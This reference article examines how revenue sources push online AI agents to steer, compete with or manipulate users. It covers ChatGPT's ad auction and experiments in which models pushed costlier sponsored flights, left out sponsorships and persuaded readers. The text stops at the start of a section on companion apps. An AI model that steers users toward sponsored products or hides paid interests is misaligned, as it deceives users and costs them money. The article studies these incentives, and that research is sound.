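# Economic incentives that lead online AI agents to compete with people or manipulate them

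## Who pays an online agent, and when steering the user pays

An online agent is software that pursues a goal on the internet by talking, buying, selling, posting or trading, with little human direction. Most now run on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. People use them to compare insurance plans, book flights or keep them company, and businesses use them to answer customers, set prices and run shops. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an open-ended instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent with that instruction would have to make its own plan, deal with suppliers and customers, and spend money, mostly without checking back.

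An agent's operator is the company or person that deploys it and earns money from it. The user is the person the agent talks to or acts for, who may or may not be paying. A free assistant that recommends running shoes still costs its operator money for every answer, so the operator has to earn that money back, perhaps from advertisers or a shoe shop. The source of the money affects how the agent treats the user, and sometimes how it treats people who have never used it.

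### The principal–agent problem

Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. For example, a borrower may ask a mortgage broker for a suitable loan. The broker knows far more about the loans on offer, and some lenders pay brokers more than others do. If the broker recommends a more expensive loan, the borrower cannot easily tell whether the broker chose it because it was the most suitable or because it paid the highest commission.

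An AI agent can depart from what its user wants even though software has no use for a commission. One reason is that instructions never cover every case. Hadfield and Koh compare a model's training objective to an incomplete contract, because nobody can be sure that what the system optimises is what the designer meant. The other reason is the operator's influence. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims shape an agent that the user thinks is working only for them. Most products built on a language model start from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see, and a few lines there can be enough to steer the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a platform's shopping agent whose system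 prompt favours certain sellers even when they charge more.

Steering here means moving a user towards an option because it pays the operator, whether or not it suits the user. An expensive recommendation does not prove steering. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models act as personal purchasing assistants with access to the profiles and email of 32 invented users. Rich and poor users made identical requests, and the models chose from a fixed list of 200 flights, 200 insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the richer users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight between Denver and Chicago and $284 a month for insurance.

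Nobody had paid for this result or asked for it. Some of it may be good service, since a well-off traveller may prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues grant that the gap alone does not show that anyone is worse off. But some models still did this when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is hard to defend as service. An operator that earned a percentage of each sale would profit from this behaviour without instructing the model to do it, and an outsider who saw only the recommendations could not tell whether the operator had given such an instruction.

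### What each source of money rewards

Online agents earn money in six main ways, and many operators combine several of them.

| Source of money | Who pays | What earns the operator more |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user, usually at a flat price | Renewals, and a low cost of serving each subscriber |
| Advertising | Companies that want the user's attention | More use, and answers that leave room for a promotion |
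| Commission | The seller, when the user buys | Sales, above all of products with a high commission |
| Engagement | Nobody directly; it turns into advertising or subscription revenue later | More messages, minutes and return visits |
| Trading on the operator's own account | Customers and the other side of each trade | Better prices than the other side gets, or getting there first |
| Fraud | The victim | A convincing story and a quick exit |

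Subscriptions come closest to making the user the customer, but they leave some conflicts between the user and the operator. At a flat price, heavy use costs the operator money, and the operator profits most from subscribers who have stopped using the service and forgotten to cancel.

Unlike the other entries, engagement is a measurement and not a payment. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) distinguishes it from other signals that developers train on. Optimising a signal that tracks the user's benefit creates no conflict. A satisfaction score tracks benefit imperfectly, but relying on one is mainly a question of competence. Engagement involves the developer's own interest, so the paper classes it as a conflict of interest, in which what earns the operator most may not be best for the user. The conflict breaches the standard of loyalty that the law applies to trustees and similar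 advisers, even if no harm follows. Correcting one bad behaviour does not remove the conflict, because the developer makes the next decision under the same incentive.

Sellers pay the operator under both advertising and commission. An advertiser may pay for attention alone, but a seller on commission pays only when the user buys, which gives the operator a stake in the user's decision. An assistant without that stake can seem bad at selling because it shows other brands, does not invent stock, and tells customers when nothing on offer meets their requirements. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) defends this as proper behaviour for a general assistant and proposes that merchants who want to close sales should run a separate agent, clearly labelled as commercial.

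Advertising can also benefit users by paying for better free service. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) mathematically models a monopoly platform that chooses its prices, quality and quantity of advertising together. In the model, advertising can fund useful service for people who would get none under subscription alone. The model also assumes that ads make the same capability less useful, because a sponsored comparison may favour a product that fits less well, and users who worry about where their data goes may hold back details that the assistant needs. In some settings, users as a whole did better under a moderate cap on advertising than under either no limit or a ban.

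In trading and fraud, unlike the other cases, the operator may have no user to serve. A trading bot makes money from whoever is on the other side of the deal, and a scam agent makes money from the person it is talking to.

### Serving, competing and manipulating

An agent serves a user when it does what is best for that user, given what the user wants. It competes with people when it goes after money, goods or attention that they also want, and it can do this honestly. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) raises the case of agents that act for well-resourced users and keep taking scarce appointment slots or bidding opportunities. Each agent serves its own user well and deceives no one, but other people lose a fair chance at the slots, and better disclosure would not restore it. The paper suggests caps and priority queues as remedies.

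Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people, hiding what matters or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons they could examine. This is close to a definition that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares with many others. The alternatives all run into counterexamples. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, since the target usually knows what is going on. Defining it as trickery excludes peer pressure. Defining it as any influence that works by something other than reason includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. A definition that covers either deceit or pressure includes more of the clear cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Some philosophers have given up on a strict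 definition. Shlomo Cohen, for example, holds that influence can be more or less manipulative, with no clear boundary.

Manipulation is even harder to tell from persuasion when the agent is commercial, because the same words can be either. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts and give the example of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge is help if the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitation if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's requirements. Even an accurate and balanced answer can steer the user toward whatever earns the operator most. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the everyday example of advice to check reviews before buying, which may be neutral guidance or promotion for a particular review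 site.

A transcript alone often cannot show whether an agent manipulated someone, because that also depends on who was paying and what the user had been led to expect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) accounts for this in its test by comparing the agent's stated intent, such as helping, with a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade or keeping the user from leaving. On this view, a clearly labelled advertisement can steer users without manipulating them, because they know to discount it.

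People also disagree about whether manipulation matters if it fails. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, which is bypassing a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person then believes or does something against their own interest. In their experiments with about 10,000 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's minds. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate outcome harm, and a rule that applies only after such harm occurs will let many attempts through.

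### When steering pays

The model below is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that an operator can move a user from the most suitable option to one that brings in more money. Let

- m be the extra revenue from the steered choice,
- d the chance that the user notices and leaves,
- V the user's future value to the operator,
- q the chance of a penalty, such as a fine or a lawsuit, and
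- F the size of that penalty.

Steering pays when

m > dV + qF.

If m = $20, V = $150 and there is no penalty, the break-even value of d is 20/150, or about 13%. If 8% of users notice and leave, the operator gains $20 per steered user and loses an average of $12 in future business, so steering earns $8. If 20% leave, the average loss is $30 and steering costs the operator $10. Adding a 2% chance of a $500 penalty, an expected cost of $10, lowers the break-even value to about 7% and changes the results as follows.

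| Chance that the user notices and leaves | No penalty | 2% chance of a $500 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | gains $8 | loses $2 |
| 20% | loses $10 | loses $20 |

Penalties matter more when users are less likely to notice steering. If users never notice, only the penalty can deter it, so the expected penalty has to exceed the full $20 gain. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the penalty must be more than $1,000 for each $20 gain; if it is 0.1%, more than $20,000.

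V, the value of a user's future business, matters just as much. It is zero for a visitor who will never come back, so without a penalty, any extra revenue makes steering profitable. Fraud is the extreme case, since a scammer expects no second sale. The term d counts only users who both notice the steering and leave, so those who notice but have nowhere else to go do not raise it. The inequality leaves out the user's own loss, so it makes no difference to the operator whether the steered product is $5 or $500 worse for the user, unless the larger loss makes the user more likely to leave or a court more likely to act.

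Without the penalty, this resembles an older result. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a firm keeps its promises when the future profits it would lose by cheating exceed the one-time gain. The price therefore has to be far enough above cost that the firm has future profits to lose.

Real advisers do not choose between steering everyone and steering no one. In Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *How (not) to Pay for Advice*, an adviser forms an estimate of the chance that a premium product suits the customer better than a basic one, and recommends it when that chance is above

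1/2 − (extra commission) / (2 × cost to the adviser of a bad match).

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends the premium product when it has more than a 50% chance of being a good match, and the advice is unbiased. If the premium product pays $20 more and a bad match costs the adviser $50 in lost reputation or legal trouble, the cut-off drops to 30%, so customers with a 35% chance of a good match are also told to buy it. Once the extra commission reaches $50, the adviser recommends the premium product to everybody and has no reason to find out what customers need. *Misselling through Agents* discusses raising the cost of a bad match by taking back the commission when a customer complains.

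Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, do a similar calculation for chat assistants over many queries. In their model, the operator should attach an ad to an answer only when the immediate revenue exceeds the long-run value of an ad-free answer, which keeps the user around and makes a paid subscription more likely. In their simulations, operators that advertised heavily earned more at first, then lost users and could not fully recover by dropping the ads later. The researchers assume that repeated ads drive people away, an assumption that is much less safe when ads are hard to recognise.

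### Costs to outsiders, and what competition does

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the parties don't weigh it when deciding. One example is the harm to a person who loses an appointment to someone else's agent. Another is the harm to publishers when an agent reads their pages and leaves out the ads that fund them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) finds no purely technical solution to the publishers' problem, because the agent's maker earns nothing from those ads and users would rather not see them. In the model by Ji and colleagues, advertising also raises the price for subscribers who see no ads. It makes the middle-priced plans less useful, so customers on the top plan are less tempted to downgrade, and the platform can charge them more for the same service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulative AI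 content could erode public trust in information systems, which would also harm honest operators.

Some of these effects are good. Hadfield and Koh discuss theoretical work in which shopping agents that follow their users' preferences imperfectly push market prices down, and buyers can be better off even after counting the agents' mistakes. But none of these effects, good or bad, is included in m, d, V, q or F, so an operator that decides by that calculation alone will ignore them.

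Competition between operators can make steering less profitable or more profitable, depending on whether users can see it. Users who notice it can switch to a rival, which raises d. Zhang and colleagues found this effect, with the best policy moving towards ad-free answers when competing assistants are available. If users cannot see the steering, d stays low whatever rivals do. The operator that steers then has an extra $20 per user, which it can spend on a lower price or a free service that an honest rival cannot match.

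In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, when customers do not realise that commissions affect advice, providers charge nothing for the advice and recover the money through a higher product price. These customers think the advice is free, and they end up worse off than if they had bought without any. Customers who understand the incentive still get somewhat biased advice, but banning commissions could make their advice worse, because some commission gives the adviser a reason to study their needs. The case for a ban therefore depends on which kind of customer is more common, and many people who chat with a free assistant have probably never thought about who pays for it.

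Competition among sellers also encourages hidden steering. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) describes product providers that compete for an adviser's recommendation by paying the adviser, which raises m. If competition between operators drives the profit on each user close to zero, V also shrinks, which weakens the reason Klein and Leffler gave for behaving well.

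Telling users about the payment may not be enough to change this. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed the number of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. When the advisers earned more for high guesses than for accurate ones, the guesses were 28% higher, and people did not correct enough for the bias even when they knew about the incentive. Users of a shopping agent are in a worse position than the guessers because nobody shows them afterwards what the agent would have recommended without the commission.

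## Paid recommendations in chat assistants

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. It first showed them to logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription. The advertising business took less than 200 days to reach the $1 billion annual rate mentioned earlier, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch and that ads were available in 89 countries. About 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

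An advertiser could pay to appear next to an assistant's answer or inside it. OpenAI sells places next to the answer and promises that the money doesn't affect the answer. Two experiments published in April 2026 tested paid placement inside the answer by telling the model who the sponsors were and giving it instructions that favoured them.

### How ChatGPT chooses and shows an ad

The advertiser provides a headline, a short description, an image and a link, and sets the most it will pay. It can also add "context hints", which describe conversations where its product may be relevant. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, these hints guide the matching but guarantee nothing, and they do not work like the exact keywords used in search advertising.

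When an eligible user sends a message, one system writes the reply and another looks for an ad. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the second system.

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It uses them to find ads that may fit.
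2. A language model trained for this job reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Further checks remove ads that are ineligible, irrelevant or unlikely to engage the user, as well as duplicates and ads that break a policy or have used up their budget.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price. The language model plays no part in this step.
5. A last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.
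6. ChatGPT places the ad below its reply, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

If the user has left personalisation on, the matching can also draw on past chats and on how the user reacted to earlier ads.

The auction is second-price and weighted by relevance. The help page gives no formula, but the usual version multiplies each bid by a relevance score and charges the winner just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose someone asks for recipes. A meal-kit company bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.8, and a credit card company bids $5 with a score of 0.5. The weighted bids are 3.2 and 2.5, so the meal-kit company wins and pays 2.5/0.8, or about $3.13 a click. The credit card company would have needed to bid more than $6.40 to win.

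When ChatGPT ads launched, OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price had fallen to $25 by June. By then, OpenAI had opened a self-service tool to smaller businesses and begun selling clicks as well as views. By August, most campaigns bid per click or used bids that the system optimises for an outcome such as a purchase.

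### What the separation removes and what it leaves

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that they are labelled and separate from answers, and that advertisers never see users' chats, only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to accounts that it knows or predicts belong to minors, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. The rule on sensitive topics applies to the conversation, so companies in related businesses can still advertise. WeightWatchers was among the advertisers whose results OpenAI publicised in October, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Users who want no ads can buy the Plus or Pro plan, or stay on the free version and accept fewer messages a day.

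The ad system's models and code are separate from those that write the replies, so a model answering a question about running shoes has no information about which shoe company is bidding, and no seller can buy a mention in the answer. OpenAI gets no fee for recommending one shoe over another, which removes the simplest form of the commission problem. ChatGPT can recommend a competitor's shoe directly above the advertiser's card.

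OpenAI still earns more when people use the free version longer, because every extra message is another chance to show an ad. Revenue also depends on the topic. A chat about a kitchen renovation can attract bids, while one about depression earns nothing under OpenAI's own rules. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* quotes the company as saying that 20% of users show "commercial intent", which leaves plenty of room for growth. If someone asks about a rattling dishwasher, advice on tightening a bracket ends the conversation, while a comparison of new dishwashers creates ad space that manufacturers will pay for.

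Selling clicks creates another conflict. An answer that fully settles the user's question leaves little reason to click on an ad below it, so a slightly less complete answer may earn more. Separating the ad code from the answer code would not stop OpenAI from acting on these incentives, because it could train or select the answering model using a measure, such as return visits, that happens to rise with ad revenue. No evidence has emerged that it does so, and its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told AdExchanger that the company wants its ads judged by whether they help people get things done, not by time spent.

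The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users without access to the training data and fine-tuning can't tell whether OpenAI has tilted the answers towards some product. Outsiders could ask the same questions from a free account and a paid one and compare the products mentioned. That would catch a crude breach of the promise, but it would miss any bias that training had put into both versions.

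OpenAI reported in March that, by its own measurements, ads had no effect on consumer trust and few users dismissed them. In August it said these measures had stayed strong. This is some evidence that the ads do not annoy people, but much weaker evidence that answers are unbiased, because people who do not notice they are being steered have no reason to lose trust.

For now, OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to keep its promise. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue by the end of 2026 and heading for total annualised revenue of more than $40 billion. Ads bring in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, which is about a fortieth of that total, or roughly a dollar for each weekly user. Secretly biased answers would put the rest of its revenue at risk. This incentive weakens as advertising grows, and Axios cites a forecast by WPP Media,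 an advertising group, that ads in generative AI will be worth $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030.

Ads are also becoming more like conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Choi (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's original conversation. Choi also describes a feature that adapts an ad's wording to the conversation around it. In October, OpenAI announced picture ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. All of these formats keep ads separate from answers, but they add more persuasive text and, in one case, a persuasive agent to the advertising.

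### What rivals do

Google and Microsoft also carry ads in their AI products. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, says that both companies draw these ads from campaigns that advertisers already run with them. Google's ads appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written parts of its search engine, and Microsoft's appear in its assistant, Copilot. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried advertising and gave it up.

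In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of ads, and it bought Super Bowl airtime to mock assistants that show them. AdExchanger describes one of its commercials, in which an unnamed rival's chatbot serves creepy ads. OpenAI made a narrower commitment. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, it said it would always offer some plan without ads but left open whether other paid plans would get them.

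A promise to carry no ads is partly easier to check than a promise of independent answers, since anyone can see whether an assistant displays ads. A secret deal to favour a product inside the answer would be equally hard to detect whether or not the company sells ads. But a company without an advertising business has less to gain from such a deal, because it has no advertisers or ad sales staff asking for better placement. The drawback is that it must cover the cost of its free users with revenue from subscribers and business customers, or give free users less. An ad-free promise is also voluntary, so a company under financial pressure can withdraw it.

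### Models that know who the sponsor is

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when the answering model has information about who is paying. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers tell the truth, say as much as the listener needs, stay relevant and speak clearly. They listed seven situations in which an assistant could earn more for its company by breaking at least one of these norms.

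| Situation | Best for the user | Best for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, of which the sponsored one costs more | Recommend the cheaper one | Recommend the sponsored one |
| The user asks to buy from a company that is not a sponsor | Make the purchase | Bring up a sponsor's equivalent |
| The assistant describes both products | Describe both honestly | Flatter the sponsored one or lie about it |
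| The user might hesitate on learning of the sponsorship | Disclose it | Leave it out |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Mention the flaw | Hide it |
| A sponsor sells a service that the assistant can perform itself | Do the task | Send the user to the sponsor |
| A sponsor's service is relevant but probably harmful | Help without it | Recommend it |

Most of the tests involved booking flights. Wu and colleagues gave each model a list of flights and used the system prompt to ask it to prioritise certain airlines, whose tickets earned the booking company a commission. They worded the request as a suggestion so that the model could decline. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial so that a model's bias for or against particular brands would not affect the result. They tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level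 and type of user. Details in the user's request implied either a well-paid or a poorly paid occupation.

In the first experiment, each model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, averaged over both types of user and both reasoning levels. The rates for well-known models ranged from 83% for Grok-4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

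On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the richer users and 48.6% of the poorer ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 62 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 57 points, although the paper gives its rate for poorer users as 0% in one place and 27% in another. Letting models reason before answering raised the rate for richer users by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer users by 9 points, though the drop could be due to chance.

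This pattern has a fairly innocent explanation, which Wu and colleagues examined by stating each user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight on the user's loss, and γ is the weight on the company's commission. Dividing by wealth makes the same loss count for less when the user is rich. For example, an extra $300 is 75% of a user's wealth if they have $400, but only 0.15% if they have $200,000. Because a model with a high β takes the user's welfare into account, it will steer rich users toward the sponsor more than poor ones. The flights are otherwise equal, so the richer user gets nothing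 for the extra $300.

Most models had a moderate or high baseline and responded to the user's loss, but few responded consistently to the size of the commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ only 0.01. The human adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model becomes more biased as the commission rises, but many of the language models seem to have reacted mainly to being told that a sponsor existed. Some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

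Two further tests ruled out the innocent explanation for these recommendations. When users could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 21.4% of the time on average. When users could afford neither, the average was 31.5%, and Grok-4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored flight to 93.3% of the poorer users.

In the second experiment, the user asked the agent to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues measured how often the model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge how it did so. The table combines the two experiments, and its ranges cover the different user types and reasoning levels.

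| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Failed to mention the sponsorship when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for how often Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight: 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones. With either set of figures, a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight and almost never described it more favourably than the flight the user had asked for, but it was the most likely to leave out the sponsorship. Grok-4.1 Fast praised the sponsored flight in about 95% of cases, yet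 disclosed the sponsorship more often than the others.

Wu and colleagues found that the models misled people by omission and emphasis, but detected no false statements about either flight, including its price, duration and stops. Averaged over all models, responses that mentioned a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the price 21% of the time. The models that left out prices were mostly older or weaker ones, such as GPT-3.5, which did so 92% of the time.

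The third experiment used maths problems instead of flights. Models acting as study assistants were given problems they could solve and a prompt encouraging them to promote a sponsored homework service when the user needed it. All of them tried to solve the problem, and most then advertised the service anyway, though the GPT models and Llama 4 Maverick did not. GPT-5.1 did much worse when the sponsor was a predatory lender, which it recommended 71% of the time, according to the paper's introduction.

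### Models told to persuade

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether real people would follow the advice, which simulated users cannot show. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers and registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and chose one to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

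Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chat assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the five conditions had about 400 people.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
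| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, with people who noticed no bias counted as zero. In the main persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did usually knew which book the assistant had been promoting.

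Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point increase between the first two rows could easily be chance, while telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points. The models used enthusiastic language for nearly every sponsored book, tailored the pitch to the reader, and wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. They rarely made things up. Success was most closely associated with adding caveats and warnings to the descriptions of unsponsored books, and next most closely with describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these correlations do not prove which tactic worked. They do suggest that checking only the sponsored product's description for exaggeration would miss a lot of the steering.

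Whether anyone was worse off is less clear. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the models had really convinced people. The test is fairly weak, since most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book worth several times as much. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book barely changed for search users but fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions, where a few people evidently felt that the assistant had misled them.

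Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment also had less to lose than buyers in a real market, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. A sponsored book was on average as good as any other and cost nothing extra, so a reader who followed the pitch lost little. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, following the advice nearly doubled the price. Real sponsorship is not random, because the sellers with the highest margins can afford the highest commissions. However, people may resist more when they are spending their own money on something expensive, and Salvi and colleagues tested only one product in a single session.

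People who used the chat assistants were also more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, even when the assistant was steering them. An operator would therefore not detect the steering by monitoring satisfaction.

### Whether "sponsored" labels work

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the label, which was meant to protect people, would reduce the effect. Participants in that condition read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, then saw "Sponsored" next to each promoted book. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

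Labels may still have some effect. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect differences of about 10 points, and their standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. They also ran the labelled condition a few weeks after the unlabelled one. But persuasion had raised the choice of sponsored books 41 points above chance, so even a 12-point reduction would leave more than two-thirds of the effect.

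Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not connect it to what the chatbot was telling them. Only the sponsored books were labeled, but much of the persuasion was in the discouraging descriptions of other books. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The result fits the coin-jar experiment described earlier, in which people who knew about an adviser's incentive still corrected for it too little.

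Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it also matters who applies the label. When the models were left to mention sponsorship themselves, they omitted it about two-thirds of the time. A label that the interface adds automatically, as in ChatGPT, at least appears every time. Neither study tested whether such a label works on a separate ad below a neutral answer. Paid content is much easier to label clearly there because all of it is inside the ad box.

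### Whether the models were only following instructions

One objection to both studies is that the models did what their operator asked. Booking sites are allowed to promote their partners, and a human employee whose manager suggested promoting certain airlines would probably do so. On this view, the results are mostly evidence about the prompts, not the models.

The objection is correct for Salvi and colleagues' study, since the prompt told the models to steer people towards sponsored books. The conclusion still holds, because the experiment measured how well the steering worked on people. Its effect on which book a reader chose doesn't depend on whether the model would have steered them without the instruction.

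Wu and colleagues go further and claim that their results reveal a model's default stance when the user's and the company's interests conflict. They offer three pieces of evidence. First, models given the same prompt behaved very differently. Second, two rewordings of the prompt did not significantly change the rates. Third, many models still recommended the sponsored flight some of the time when told to act only in the customer's interest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did so in more than 90% of cases, which is hard to explain as obedience.

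This evidence shows that models differ in how far they will go along with an operator, but not that they would favour sponsors without being asked. Developers train models to take requests in a system prompt seriously, even when they are phrased as suggestions, so some of the 83% for Grok-4.1 Fast must be ordinary compliance. It is harder to excuse models for not mentioning the sponsorships, because Wu and colleagues describe their prompt as asking the model to prioritise certain airlines, and a model can do that while telling the user why.

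Comparing the two studies suggests that a model's own restraint may protect users mainly when the operator has not firmly decided to push sponsored products. When the operator only hinted that it wanted the sponsor favoured, models ranged from rarely doing so to nearly always doing so. When the operator directly ordered models to persuade, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among their five models, although with about 80 people per model in each condition they could have missed moderate ones. Those five included Claude Opus 4.5, the most restrained of the five models in Wu and colleagues' flight-recommendation test above. An operator with enough money at stake can write a firmer prompt at almost no cost.

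### Ads kept outside the answer

In both experiments, the model that gave the advice had the sponsor's interests in its instructions. OpenAI says the model that writes ChatGPT's answers never gets such instructions, so neither experiment tested ChatGPT's advertising as OpenAI describes it. The results apply more directly to assistants that sellers run themselves, such as a travel site's booking agent, and to any chat assistant whose operator decides to sell recommendations.

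The closest comparison to ChatGPT's ads is the condition in which Salvi and colleagues' assistant listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In that condition, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 20% expected by chance. ChatGPT's ads are labeled and appear below the answer, which should make them less influential, but OpenAI also matches them to the conversation, which could make them more influential than the study's randomly chosen sponsored books.

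Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled persuasion condition, in which 55.5% chose a sponsored book. In both cases, people know the system has something to sell and keep talking to it. The comparison is imperfect because someone who clicks on an ad has already shown an interest in that company, and an agent that speaks for one company cannot pose as a neutral guide to the whole market. It could still disparage competitors when the user mentions them. The feature that adapts ad wording to the conversation resembles tailoring the pitch to the reader, which was one of the three tactics in the experiment most strongly associated with a sponsored choice.

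OpenAI could measure the effect directly by withholding ads from a random group of users and comparing what the two groups bought, what they paid and whether they were still happy with their purchases a month later. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that the company is exploring regional experiments with three measurement firms, but these are meant to measure how many extra sales the ads bring to advertisers. In such a test, a sale counts as a success even if the buyer would have been better off with a cheaper product or none at all.

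## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, mentor or romantic partner over many conversations. Replika and Chai, two of the best-known companion apps, have millions of active users, and about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A companion app sells conversation, so its operator has a reason to keep users talking.

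### What a goodbye is worth

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Some give users a daily allowance of free messages and charge for more. Others charge for particular kinds of conversation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how Replika began charging for erotic messages. Longer conversations create more space for ads and use up free allowances sooner. Subscribers who feel attached to a companion are also more likely to renew.

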